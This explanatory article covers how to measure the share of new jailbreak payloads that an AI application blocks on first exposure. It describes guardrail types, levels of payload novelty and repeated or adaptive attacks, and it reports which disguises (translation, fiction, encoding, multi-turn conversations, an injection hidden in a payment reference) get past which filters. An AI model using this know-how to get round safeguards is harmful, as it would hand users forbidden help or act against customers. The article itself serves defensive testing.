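# Measuring how well language-model applications block new jailbreak payloads on first exposure

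## Jailbreaks and the defences of an application

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue or answer the text it receives. Most people use one through an application, which is a product built on the model, such as a help desk or coding assistant. The operator of the application adds instructions, filters, tools and monitoring. Operators want their applications to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons, but some users look for wordings that get the help anyway. A jailbreak is an input that makes a system give help that its safeguards exist to prevent. A payload is one concrete input, or one fixed sequence of inputs, that carries a jailbreak.

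Once operators have seen a payload, they can write a rule against it or retrain a filter on it. They have only their existing defences against a payload that nobody has used before. The first-exposure block rate is the share of new payloads that an application blocks the first time it receives them, before anyone updates the application in response.

### The path of a request

A hypothetical bank has an assistant on its website that answers questions about accounts and fees, looks up the customer's own transactions and prepares transfers for the customer to confirm. A user asks it how to move cash through several accounts without triggering the bank's money-laundering checks.

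The application places that question in a longer text before sending it to the model. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) divide this text into three parts: the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions; the user's message; and data, such as documents, web pages or lookup results. The bank's system prompt might limit the model to discussing banking, and the data might be the customer's last thirty transactions. The model receives all three parts as one stream, and any part can influence what it does. Developers train models to follow the operator and the user and to treat data only as material to work with, but Damianakis and Psounis cite measurements in which widely used models do not reliably separate instructions from data.

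An input filter checks the message before the model runs. This is a guardrail, a separate filter or classifier that inspects the model's inputs or outputs. If it flags the question, the application sends back a standard refusal and the model never processes the question. If the question passes, the model may still refuse, because its training leads it to decline many harmful requests and the bank may have written prohibitions into the system prompt. If the model answers anyway, an output filter can still catch the draft and replace it with a refusal. Finally, staff or software monitor stored conversations for signs of abuse. Monitoring can lead to a closed account or a new rule, but it cannot take back an answer that the user has already read, so a late catch perhaps should not count as a block.

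Large developers layer their defences in much the same way. In a 2026 post on the cybersecurity safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring.

An application's first-exposure block rate has to be measured across the filter and the model together, because attacks that all get past the filter can differ widely in how often they get past the model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared guardrails in front of Llama-3-8B, a small, now old open model, and counted an attack as successful only if it got past both the guardrail and the model's own refusals. Prompt Guard, a light classifier made by Meta, let through all 315 harmful questions in Bengali, but only 4.4 percent of them drew a fully harmful answer from the model. Prompt Guard also let through everything from X-Teaming, an automated attack that adapts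 over several turns of conversation, and 91 percent of those attempts succeeded.

### Request, technique and payload

What the bank's user wants is advice on evading money-laundering checks. That is the harmful request, and it stays the same however the user words it. The technique is the general method of disguise, for instance setting the request inside a piece of fiction. The payload is the finished text that arrives at the application. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, express the relation as a function, which in the vocabulary used here reads

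payload = T(harmful request),

where T is the transformation that the technique performs. They then judge the model's reply against the original request and leave the payload out of the judgement, because T may change the wording so much that the payload no longer shows what the attacker wanted. A tester therefore needs a record of the request behind each payload. Without it, nobody can tell a reply that delivers the forbidden help from one that plays along with the story and delivers nothing.

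Requests and techniques vary independently. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, took 264 plain harmful prompts from eleven categories of harm and transformed them with twelve known attacks, so that the same request appears both bare and disguised. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, cut the technique finer still. They collected 67 building blocks, which attackers can combine, and they call a combination with every detail fixed a variant; the variant is the unit they run and score, and corresponds to a payload. Even under restrictive rules of combination, the 67 blocks yield more than 100 million variants. Techniques are far fewer, and related ones form families: *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts them into seven, among them impersonation and fictional scenarios, persuasion, and encoding. A payload can thus be new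 to the letter while its technique is years old, and how much such novelty should count is a question in itself. (Usage varies, too. For Damianakis and Psounis the payload is only the words that state the request.)

Across the eight open-weight systems that Maple and colleagues tested, disguising the prompts raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08 to 18.65 percent. Three of the eight, however, gave fewer unsafe replies to the disguised prompts than to the plain ones. These three may be robust, or the automated judges may have made errors. The systems may also have refused because they detected the disguise, largely regardless of the harmful content inside. If so, their good scores would be fragile, because a new disguise would lack the features that trigger the refusal. They would also refuse harmless questions in a familiar disguise.

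### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user tries to defeat the safeguards. The bank's assistant also faces attacks in which the user is the victim. For example, a fraudster sends a customer a small payment and writes an instruction to the assistant in the reference field. When the customer later asks for a summary of recent transactions, the assistant reads the instruction and may act on it. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the application reads. In a direct injection, the attacker types the overriding instructions into the user's message.

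Damianakis and Psounis call an attack a jailbreak if it targets the model's safety training, and an injection if it uses untrusted text to override an operator's or user's instructions. By these definitions, an attack can be either one or both. Making a support assistant recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because the model wasn't trained to refuse this. A disguised request for dangerous content, sent to a model without a system prompt, is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there are no instructions to override. A bank customer who types text that overrides the bank's rules to get advice on laundering money has done both. Defining a jailbreak as getting help that the *system's* safeguards exist to prevent is somewhat broader than their definition, since an application's safeguards include the operator's own rules. The tester has to set a rule in advance for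 classifying attacks that are both jailbreaks and injections.

The block rate on first exposure can be used for both jailbreaks and prompt injections, provided that the tester counts them separately. They arrive through different channels and often pass through different filters. A successful jailbreak produces a harmful answer, while a successful injection might cause an unwanted transfer. An application that stopped 90 of 100 new jailbreaks and 10 of 25 new injections would have a pooled block rate of 80 percent, even though it stopped only 40 percent of the injections. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, also has a separate benchmark for indirect prompt injection among the 17 in its public tracker.

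### How guardrails recognise an attack

The simplest guardrails are rules, which are lists of words or text patterns. They take little compute, and anyone can see why a rule was triggered. Wang and colleagues expect rules to falter as soon as a technique departs from the listed patterns. This is very likely right, because a rule stops a new payload only if that payload shares the pattern with an old one.

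Trained classifiers learn a boundary between harmful and harmless text from labelled examples. Wang and colleagues argue that these classifiers capture more complex patterns than rules do and so generalise better to new attacks. They base this argument on the classifiers' design and did not test it on attacks withheld from training. A classifier has a fair chance of catching a new payload that resembles its training examples in the features it learned, and a poorer chance if the payload uses a language or format missing from those examples. Some guardrails of this type use a single statistic. A perplexity filter, for example, flags text that a language model assigns a very low probability, which helps against gibberish but hardly at all against fluent prose.

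A third type of defence has a second language model judge the message, sometimes after stating what the user seems to want. Because the judgement is based on meaning, a new disguise won't necessarily defeat it. But a disguise that works on the first model may also work on the second, since both are language models. This defence also uses more computing and can slow the reply.

The fourth type measures signals inside the model while it works, such as its activations. These signals may show that the model is about to help with something harmful, however the request is worded. Measuring them requires access to the model's internals, so a bank that rents its model over the internet depends on the supplier to do it. Kumari reports in *Explained*, a newspaper article from November 2026, that OpenAI is developing classifiers of this kind that can interrupt a response and block tool use.

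Wang and colleagues' results give some idea of how unevenly these methods carry over from one technique to another. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each of four guardrails let through. The first set contains jailbreak prompts collected from real users, the second contains prompts that end in machine-optimised, mostly unreadable text, the third contains the Bengali questions, and the fourth contains attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

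| Guardrail | What it relies on | Collected prompts | Optimised endings | Bengali | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Filter | Probability of the text | 100 | 62 | 100 | 100 |
| Prompt Guard | Trained classifier | 0 | 8 | 100 | 99.5 |
| GradSafe | Signals inside the model | 59.9 | 77 | 91.7 | 86.3 |
| GuardReasoner (on inputs) | Language model that reasons first | 0.9 | 0 | 34.9 | 74 |

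Prompt Guard's performance ranges from perfect to useless within one row. GuardReasoner performs best overall but still misses about three quarters of multi-turn attacks. These attack methods were all public at the time, so the figures do not measure first exposure. They do show that it is risky to assume a defence that scores well against one technique will do equally well against the next.

Where a defence is placed matters as well as its type. An output filter has an advantage against new disguises because the answer must contain something harmful to be useful to the attacker. When Wang and colleagues placed a guardrail named WildGuard on the model's outputs, the success rate of one automated attack, LLM-Fuzzer, fell from 49 to 9 percent. The same filter did not reduce the success rate of X-Teaming, which was 91 percent without it and 95 percent with it.

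### Success rates, false alarms and the bank's fifty payloads

Most published results are attack success rates, meaning the share of attack attempts that succeed, but researchers define "attempt" and "success" differently. Wang and colleagues used a strict definition of success: a language model graded each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted. Other testers count any reply that a judge labels unsafe. The definition of an attempt matters at least as much. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives Gray Swan's results for prompt injection "within 15 attacks", which range from 2.3 percent for the best model to 94.3 percent for the worst. These figures are not comparable with single-attempt rates. If each try had an independent 5 percent chance of working, an attacker with 15 tries would succeed at least once about 54 percent of the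 time. Maple and colleagues conclude that differences in prompts, attacks, judges and scoring rules make attack success rates from different benchmarks hard to compare.

If each payload in a single set is tried once and is either stopped or successful, the block rate is 100 percent minus the attack success rate. The first-exposure block rate differs in that it counts only the first exposure to each new payload and measures the response of the whole application.

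A block rate needs to be reported with a false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that the application wrongly blocks, because an application that refuses everything would score 100 percent. The false-positive rate depends heavily on which legitimate requests the tester picks. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of guardrails, the highest rate was 8.3 percent on ordinary instructions and 22.1 percent on harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark that covers financial crime among other subjects, addresses this by pairing every adversarial prompt with a benign counterpart. Some operators accept false positives on purpose. Anthropic says that its classifiers block some probably harmless requests as a "safety margin", and that it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A bank can tolerate fewer false positives, because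 its customers have ordinary reasons to ask about fraud, large cash deposits and frozen accounts. If its assistant receives 100,000 legitimate questions in a quarter, a false-positive rate of 1 percent means that it wrongly blocks 1,000 of them.

Suppose that 50 new jailbreak payloads reach the bank's assistant in one quarter (the bank counts injections separately). The assistant stops 40 of them at their first appearance, through the input filter, the model's own refusal or the output filter. The other ten succeed. The first-exposure block rate for the quarter is 40 divided by 50, or 80 percent, though the small sample makes this figure quite uncertain. The bank's engineers then study the ten that got through and write fixes. Those ten are now known payloads, so stopping them the next quarter does not raise the assistant's first-exposure block rate.

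## What makes a payload new

A tester who calls a payload new has to specify what about it is new and to whom. Suppose the bank's engineers change the assistant so that it blocks the ten payloads that got through, and a week later an eleventh arrives that differs from one of the ten by a few synonyms. The eleventh is new as a string of characters, but blocking it would be weak evidence that the assistant can block unfamiliar payloads.

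### Levels of novelty

| Level | What is new | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Spelling, synonyms, or the request inside a fixed template | A known role-play text with a few words changed |
| Variant | A detail of a known technique | A role play with a freshly written story |
| Combination | The joining of known techniques | A role play that is also encoded |
| Technique | The method of disguise | A kind of rewriting that no list contains |
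| Family | The principle behind a group of techniques | A disguise that fits none of the recognised families |

An attacker can produce new wording with almost no effort. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) drew many of its examples from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The site's texts were templates in which a user replaced only a placeholder with a harmful request. In the paper, "payload" means the request alone and "exploit" means the text around it. One text rule that matches the template catches every such copy, so a tester who counted each copy as new could push the block rate close to 100 percent.

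The mix of levels affects the score even without such padding. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of a ten-month stream of jailbreaks and harmless queries from 2023, then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent. The decline was mild partly because the attacks changed gradually. The researchers sampled jailbreaks from the website in proportion to their votes, so popular old ones probably kept reappearing, and the 5.5 percent is not a miss rate for new payloads alone. When they retrained the detector every week on its own labels, it kept up with the drift, but they warn that this method fails against completely novel attacks.

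Suppose that of the 50 payloads that reached the bank's assistant, 30 were variants, 15 were combinations and 5 used new techniques. If the assistant stopped 28 of the variants, 11 of the combinations and 1 of the payloads that used new techniques, the overall rate is still 80 percent, but the rate for new techniques is 20 percent. With the same defences, the overall rate would have been higher in a quarter when variants made up a larger share of the payloads.

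The kind of harm can be new as well. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes the production guardrail of the Chinese security company Sangfor, distinguishes novelty of form from novelty of content. A payload that is new in form disguises a familiar request, for example by rewriting it in classical Chinese. One that is new in content concerns a harm missing from the guardrail's training, such as coaching in gambling, and may be plainly worded. A tester should record novelty of content separately from the five levels because it is a property of the request, not the disguise.

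### New to whom

A payload can be new to the application, to the guardrail's training data, to the guardrail's maker, to the public, or to everyone. Nobody can confirm that a payload is new to everyone, because attackers do not publish all their payloads.

Whether a payload is new to the public is easier to check, but this test can easily mislead. 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that pays researchers for reports of flaws in generative AI, accepts only bugs that are "original, unreported / non-public". In October 2026, 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* showed 92 published reports and counted another 790 hidden ones. Paying customers see reports long before the public does, and vendors use them to repair their systems. Most of this collection is therefore unknown to the public but already known to some defenders.

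Researchers often count a payload as new if the guardrail was not trained on it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports testing LlamaGuard-8B, a guardrail model, on 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts and 300 disguised versions of them. The guardrail blocked 72 percent of the plain prompts and did much worse on the disguised ones, which the paper calls "unseen". The disguises came from published methods and were unseen only in the sense that the guardrail had not trained on them. Ming and colleagues likewise count role play among the techniques that were novel to Sangfor's guardrail, although they call it "one of the oldest jailbreak techniques". Such tests measure how well a classifier generalises, but not how well it blocks a technique before anyone could have prepared for it, because the guardrail's maker could have read about the technique years earlier.

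The first-exposure block rate depends on what the defender could have known. Here, "the defender" means everyone who maintains part of the application's defences: the operator, the guardrail's maker and the model's supplier. If the maker of the bank's guardrail has seen a payload and written a rule for it, the payload is not new to the bank's assistant, even if no one at the bank has heard of it.

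### Zero-days and n-days

Security engineers call a flaw a "zero-day" when the defender has had no time to fix it. According to Wordfence's *Understanding Zero Day Exploits & Disclosures*, software pirates in the 1990s sorted programs on their bulletin boards by the number of days since release, so "30 Day" software had been out for a month. TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability* adds that "zero-day" meant hackers had taken the software from a developer's system before its release. The term later spread to the flaws that made such thefts possible, and to the time vendors had to fix them. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research institute RAND, define a zero-day vulnerability as one for which nobody has publicly released a fix. The "zero" refers to the number of days the vendor has known about the flaw.

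Once a flaw is public, it becomes an n-day, where n is the number of days since disclosure. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) applies this term to jailbreaks. The "n-day probes" that 0DIN distributes are known payloads, because 0DIN has already disclosed them to vendors and then published them. Testers use them to check that old flaws stay fixed. In slides on the RAND study, Ablon (2017) sorts vulnerabilities into publicly unknown, publicly known, and somewhere in between.

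By analogy with a zero-day software flaw, a zero-day payload is one that the defender does not know when it arrives, so no specific fix exists. Engineers can find and change the code that causes a software flaw, which stops every attack that depends on it. But a language model has no such code, because its tendency to comply with a disguised request is spread across billions of learned numbers. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*, Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe the two repairs their team at Cisco uses instead. Analysts can quickly write a signature, a text rule that rewording can defeat. Retraining a detector takes longer and may cause it to block harmless inputs that it used to accept.

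Bounty programme rules reflect this difference. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty, although it runs private campaigns for some of them. It considers other flaws outside its listed categories if, among other conditions, they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". 0DIN gives the vendor of a flawed application up to 120 days to fix it before publication. It sets no deadline for flaws in models, and publishes when it judges that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. A jailbreak therefore often has no patch date to count from.

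Another difference is that a zero-day vulnerability is by definition a real weakness, whereas a zero-day payload may fail on its first try because an existing filter happens to catch it. A block rate makes sense only because new payloads can fail. Antivirus software can likewise catch new malware, and both Piet and colleagues and Swanda and colleagues compare jailbreak detection with malware detection. Swanda and colleagues also say that no known approach can prevent novel attacks, which is true if "prevent" means stopping all of them.

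### Five hard cases

The rulings below all depend on whether the defender could have put a specific fix in place before the payload arrived.

An old payload translated into a low-resource language, meaning one with little training text, should count as a new variant of a known technique. If the defender had already trained on translations of its known payloads into that language, the translated payload should count as known. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) dates the publication of jailbreaks in low-resource languages to 3 October 2023, and *DecipherGuard* (2025) includes translation into Zulu in its standard set of ten attacks. But a text rule for the English payload will not match the Zulu version, and knowing the technique doesn't guarantee a fix. Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor's automated updates failed twice on an attack in a low-resource language because the models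 that write the training examples are weak in such languages.

A payload that joins two published techniques counts as a new combination, not a new technique, and the tester records both techniques. If somebody has already published the same combination, a fresh text that uses it is only a variant. 0DIN has accepted several reports that combine familiar methods, which suggests that its reviewers regard a combination as original. This is reasonable, because a filter trained to recognise each disguise separately may still miss the two together. But if every combination counted as a new technique, the category would be too broad to be useful. The 67 building blocks that Timm and colleagues collected can form 2,211 pairs, counting any that do not fit together.

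A payload that circulated privately before the guardrail was trained counts as new if the guardrail's maker had no access to it. Software exploits are a close parallel. The Intercept (2017) reports that the exploits in the RAND study had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, and that about a quarter lasted a decade or longer, so a vendor could be seeing a very old flaw for the first time. The payload is not new if the maker subscribed to a service that listed it or collected training text from the forum where it circulated, because the maker could have prepared for it, even if no one noticed it.

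*A payload that the guardrail's vendor saw at another customer the day before* counts as known by default, even though the bank has never seen it. The vendor is part of the bank's defence, and a day can be long enough to respond. Cisco's team collects new threats every night, and Sangfor's system needs 16 to 24 hours to train its guardrail against one. If the bank's assistant blocks the payload, it may do so because of a rule that the vendor added overnight. The payload can count as new only if the vendor's release log shows that no part of the guardrail changed after the first sighting. A tester without access to the log should leave the payload out, since a quick repair could be mistaken for an ability to block new payloads.

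*An old technique aimed at a new kind of harm.* Thal observes that attackers use the same technique to seek content about drugs, weapons and copyrighted text. 0DIN now requires each jailbreak report to demonstrate the technique on at least two of its standard tests of harm, so it treats attacks on different harms as uses of a single technique. A payload is known if the attacker has only put a different request into a known template, because a rule for the template still works, but it is a new variant if the attacker has written a fresh text.

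The tester also has to check that the application's safeguards covered the new harm at the time. If they did not, the payload is not a jailbreak, and letting it through reveals a gap in policy. Ming and colleagues tested eight open-source guardrails on false claims about which country a territory belongs to. None scored above 27.05 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed threats and false alarms. The makers of these guardrails may well never have meant to block such claims, so the scores are poor evidence of how easily a disguise gets past the guardrails.

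### Checking a claim of novelty

Dates are the most useful evidence. The tester compares the earliest date the defender could have obtained the payload with the date the defences last changed. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* gives dates for 32 published attacks, from November 2022 to November 2024. Sangfor put the first guardrail in Ming and colleagues' study into service on 30 March 2026, so all 32 attacks were old by then, whatever the guardrail's training data contained. Each filter, rule set, system prompt and model in an application has its own update date. The latest date is the safe choice, because any of these parts could contain a fix.

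However, a first-seen date proves only that a payload existed by that day. 0DIN splits the reward when a second researcher reports the same serious flaw within seven days of the first, and it uses the timestamps in its own database to decide who reported first. This rule suggests that people do find the same flaw independently, so a tester who wrote a payload yesterday cannot be certain that nobody else had it first. Asking the guardrail's maker to search its records is a better check than searching the web alone.

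To tell new techniques from new variants, testers need an agreed list of known techniques. ATLAS, MITRE's widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, treats jailbreaking as a single technique, *LLM Jailbreak*, so by that list no jailbreak technique could be new. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Taxonomy* is more suitable because it divides categories into strategies and strategies into techniques. The hierarchy in *Guarding the Guardrails* is another candidate. Testers should note the version of whichever list they choose. MITRE (2026) has moved ATLAS to monthly releases, so a technique missing in May might be listed in June. Some cases will still be borderline, so it is sensible to have two people classify each payload separately and to call a technique new only if neither can place it.

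A program can also measure how far a text lies from the guardrail's training data. Ming and colleagues do this with an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and lower the more they diverge. The novelty score of a text *x* is its mean cosine distance from its *k* nearest training samples, where *k* is 10:

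s(x) = (1/k) × Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

Here φ(x) is the vector of the text, and the sum runs over the ten nearest samples *x′*. If the ten cosines average 0.7, the score is 0.3.

Ming and colleagues compute the same score for every training sample, leaving that sample out of the comparison. They set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of these scores, which 1 percent of the training samples exceed, and treat live conversations above it as candidates. If the bank's 100,000 legitimate questions resembled the training data, about 1,000 of them would exceed the cut-off. Sangfor's system therefore groups the candidates into clusters and passes on only those with at least 30 conversations. Staff then decide whether a cluster is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what users ask, or noise. The system recalculates the cut-off after each retraining, so that a harm the guardrail has learned no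 longer appears novel.

Ming and colleagues use this method to find new kinds of harm, but not new jailbreak techniques. They warn that for techniques, "open-ended variety makes automatic detection unreliable", and Sangfor's staff collect them by hand from customers, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums. Their trial of the *AdaptiveGuard* system gives this warning some support. Its anomaly detector, which works differently from their method, flagged nothing for two of six new threats and only 20 to 60 percent of the examples for the other four, three of which were jailbreak techniques. A likely reason is that hostile text is not always unusual. A new disguise can read like ordinary fiction, and a harmless question in a rare dialect can be unlike anything in the training data.

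Selecting only payloads that are distant from the training data would also make the block rate too low, because it would favour those that a trained classifier is most likely to miss. Distance is better used to find near-copies. When the distance is very small, testers should look up the nearest training sample and check whether the payload is just a rewording of it. Even this check requires access to the training data, which an operator that rents its guardrail rarely has.

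### A working definition and a record

A payload is new to an application if it differs from every known payload in more than wording and nobody who maintains the application's defences could have obtained it before those defences were last updated. The tester reports the level of novelty alongside the result. Near-copies of the same new payload count as one.

0DIN's *Bug Bounty Program QuickStart Guide* asks researchers to submit the prompt, the response, the technique, and the model and interface they used. Swanda and colleagues store the technique, the kind of harm and the generation settings with every attack they produce. A record of a payload's novelty needs some of the same fields, plus dates. The entries below are invented.

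| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Payload | No. 31; exact text in restricted storage |
| Request and kind of harm | Evading money-laundering checks; financial crime, prohibited since launch |
| Techniques | Fictional scenario and translation; name and version of the list |
| Level of novelty | Combination |
| First seen by the public | No match found up to 2 October 2026 |
| First seen by the guardrail's maker and model's supplier | No match in their records, confirmed in writing |
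| First seen by the application | 5 October 2026 |
| Last update | Rules 28 September, guardrail 14 September, model 3 August |
| Nearest known payload | No. 12; distance from training data not available |
| Reviewers | Two, in agreement |

If the guardrail's maker or the model's supplier refuses to search its records, the tester should mark the payload's novelty as unconfirmed and report its result separately.

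## What counts as a first exposure

Payload no. 31 reached the bank's assistant on the morning of 5 October, when the text rules were one week old and the guardrail three. Suppose the assistant answered it, an engineer added a rule at noon, and the rule blocked the same text that afternoon. Only the morning failure counts towards the first-exposure block rate, because the payload was already known by the afternoon.

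### The state of the defence

A first exposure occurs when a new payload reaches a version of the application that no person or software has changed in response to it. This excludes any result that follows a text rule written for the payload, retraining on it, a warning about it in a shared threat feed (a list of new attacks that vendors and customers exchange), or a decision by a staff member who has read it. Updates made for other reasons are acceptable if the tester knows which version was running. Antivirus testers apply the same principle when they freeze a scanner on a given date and test it on malware that appears later.

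The version includes the settings as well as the model, the system prompt and the filters. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes a test of 15 commercial models. When Cisco's researchers switched on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which has the model work through a problem before answering, the success rate of attacks spread over several turns fell from 88.3 to 43.5 percent. A tester who didn't record that setting could mistake the drop for a fix.

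A defence may react to a payload during the first exposure, but it may not use anything it gained from an earlier arrival of the same payload. For example, an output filter that was already running when the payload arrived may replace a harmful draft. If a bank employee watching the conversation cuts it off, the customer gets no harmful answer, but a tester can't hold that employee's judgement fixed and repeat the test. It is better to record stops by human reviewers separately.

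### Learning filters, hourly updates, bans and long conversations

Some filters learn online, adjusting after each message or small batch of messages. For these filters, only the first arrival of a payload counts as a first exposure, even if the second comes a minute later. The harder problem is that the filter keeps learning during the test. By the fiftieth payload, it has already learned from 49 others, some of which may use the same technique. The tester should therefore save a copy of the filter before the test and restore it after every payload. If the vendor doesn't allow this, the tester can send the payloads in random order and check whether the block rate is higher in the second half of the test than in the first.

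A vendor that updates its guardrail every hour releases more than 2,000 versions in a quarter. The bank can still calculate a quarterly rate if it logs which version screened each payload, but the result is an average over all those versions. If a payload first arrives at 10:20 and the vendor collects it for the 11:00 update, any copy that arrives after 11:00 is a known payload. A conversation that runs across the update is usable only if the vendor collected nothing from its opening messages.

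Suppose next that the assistant automatically closes an account after the third suspicious message. The ban is part of the defence because the operator set it up in advance. If a payload consists of five messages and the ban cuts it off at the third, before any harmful answer, the assistant has blocked it. If an attacker sends three separate payloads and then a fourth, the closed account stops the fourth before any filter or model has processed it. The bank learns nothing about the fourth payload from this, so the tester should exclude the result and send the payload again from a new account. A ban that staff impose the next morning doesn't count, because it comes after the attack.

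The last case is a payload that the assistant refuses at turn two and answers at turn nine. If the attacker fixed all nine messages in advance, they count as one exposure to one payload, which the assistant failed to block despite its refusal at turn two. If the attacker wrote the third message after reading the refusal, the conversation is an adaptive attack, meaning one that the attacker revises in response to the defence. Operators often can't tell from a log which of these happened. When they can't, they should count the whole conversation once, by its final outcome, and mark it as possibly adaptive.

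Ending a test at the first refusal would make many systems look safer than they are. In Cisco's test, as SC Media reports, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7 percent of the time with single messages and 24.7 percent with longer conversations. VentureBeat describes a steeper rise for the older GPT-5.2, from 4.3 to 78.5 percent, in a test by the security firm Promptfoo. The ranking of models can also change. Amazon's Nova Micro failed on 64.9 percent of Cisco's single messages but only 30.9 percent of its conversations. Cisco counted 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations, so differences in content between the two sets may explain part of the gaps in its results.

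### The payload's first attempt and the attacker's first attempt

"First" refers to the payload, not the person who sends it. If an attacker sends thirty different payloads that all fail and then succeeds with a new one, the successful attempt is still that payload's first exposure. If someone who has never used the assistant pastes in a text that has been on a forum for a year, the attempt doesn't count as a first exposure because the payload is already known.

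An attacker may have refined a payload before its first exposure, either against the bank's own assistant or against another product. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, analysed a public attack competition and found that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on an earlier competition, Zou puts the share of attacks that carry over to other models at 15 to 50 percent. A bank that runs a fairly weak model may therefore receive payloads refined on a strong one. Such payloads will give a lower block rate than first drafts, so the tester should record how the attackers developed them, if known.

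Because near-copies count as one payload, the first-exposure block rate does not measure whether an attacker succeeds by persisting. If the assistant blocks an attacker's first draft but answers the fourth rewording, the payload still counts as blocked. Counting every rewording as new would not solve this, because an attacker could then raise the block rate by sending hundreds of hopeless variations. A tester has to measure persistence separately.

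### Sending the same payload again

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, using probabilities they calculate, so the same payload can fail once and succeed later against an unchanged application. BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that failed attempts could suddenly succeed "even with identical content" in a month-long challenge run by the security company Pangea, in which more than 800 people made nearly 330,000 attempts.

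So a payload has some probability of getting through, and its first exposure is a single draw. Let *b* be the chance that the application blocks one try. The chance that it blocks two tries in a row is *b* multiplied by the chance that it blocks the second after having blocked the first. If the tries are independent, the earlier result makes no difference and the second chance is also *b*. Repeating this step for *k* tries gives

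P(all k tries blocked) = b × b × … × b = b^k.

With *b* = 0.8, the chance of blocking every try is 64 percent for two tries, 33 percent for five and about 11 percent for ten. To have an 80 percent chance of blocking all ten, the application would need about a 97.8 percent chance of blocking each one.

Independence is a strong assumption, though, and real attacks violate it in both directions. A text rule that matches a payload will match it every time, so repeating the payload doesn't help the attacker. The table compares three hypothetical assistants that all have an expected first-exposure block rate of 80 percent on the same 50 payloads.

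| How the assistant treats the 50 payloads | Blocked at the first try | Blocked on all ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks each one with a probability of 80 percent | 80% | 11% |
| Always blocks 30 and blocks the other 20 half the time | 80% | 60% |
| Always blocks 40 and never blocks the other 10 | 80% | 80% |

In general, if *p* is the chance of blocking a particular payload, the expected block rate on the first try, *b*, is the average of *p* over all payloads, and the expected rate of blocking all *k* identical tries is the average of *p*^*k*. For two or more tries, this average is at least as large as *b*^*k*, and it is larger whenever *p* differs between payloads. The simple formula *b*^*k* therefore gives an operator the worst case for identical repeats, and the actual rate may be higher.

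An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts. If the chance of a block starts at 80 percent and falls by five percentage points with each revision, the assistant has only a 0.3 percent chance of blocking all ten tries, compared with 11 percent if the chance stays at 80 percent. Repetition can also work against the attacker, because a run of suspicious messages is easier to notice than a single one.

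### How success grows with the number of tries

Published results suggest that the attack success rate rises quickly with more tries, but less quickly than it would if the tries were independent. The next table gives results from tests of indirect prompt injection. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals but still falls*. The others come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan supplied the benchmark for both. The last column gives 1 − *b*^k, calculated from the single-try figure.

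| Model | Tries | Success with one try | Success within all tries | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |

The most likely reason for the shortfall is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Anthropic reports more direct evidence from Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios against Claude Opus 5 in its thinking mode, and 0.56 percent of the attempts succeeded. If the scenarios had been equally easy to attack, Shade would have succeeded at least once in about 27 of them, but it did so in only 13. In a similar test in which the model operated a computer's graphical interface, about 15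 of 2,800 attempts (0.54 percent) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios.

These tests allow the attacks to vary between attempts, so they don't isolate the model's randomness as sending the same text many times would. But they do show how much the result depends on the unit counted. The coding result could correctly be reported as 99.4 percent of attempts blocked or as 27 of 40 scenarios defended. Zou reports an even wider gap from the earlier competition, where about one conversation in 25 led to a violation but participants eventually broke every agent.

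### Attackers who adapt

The best-known study of adaptive attacks on these defences is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with methods that kept revising the attack in response to the results. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

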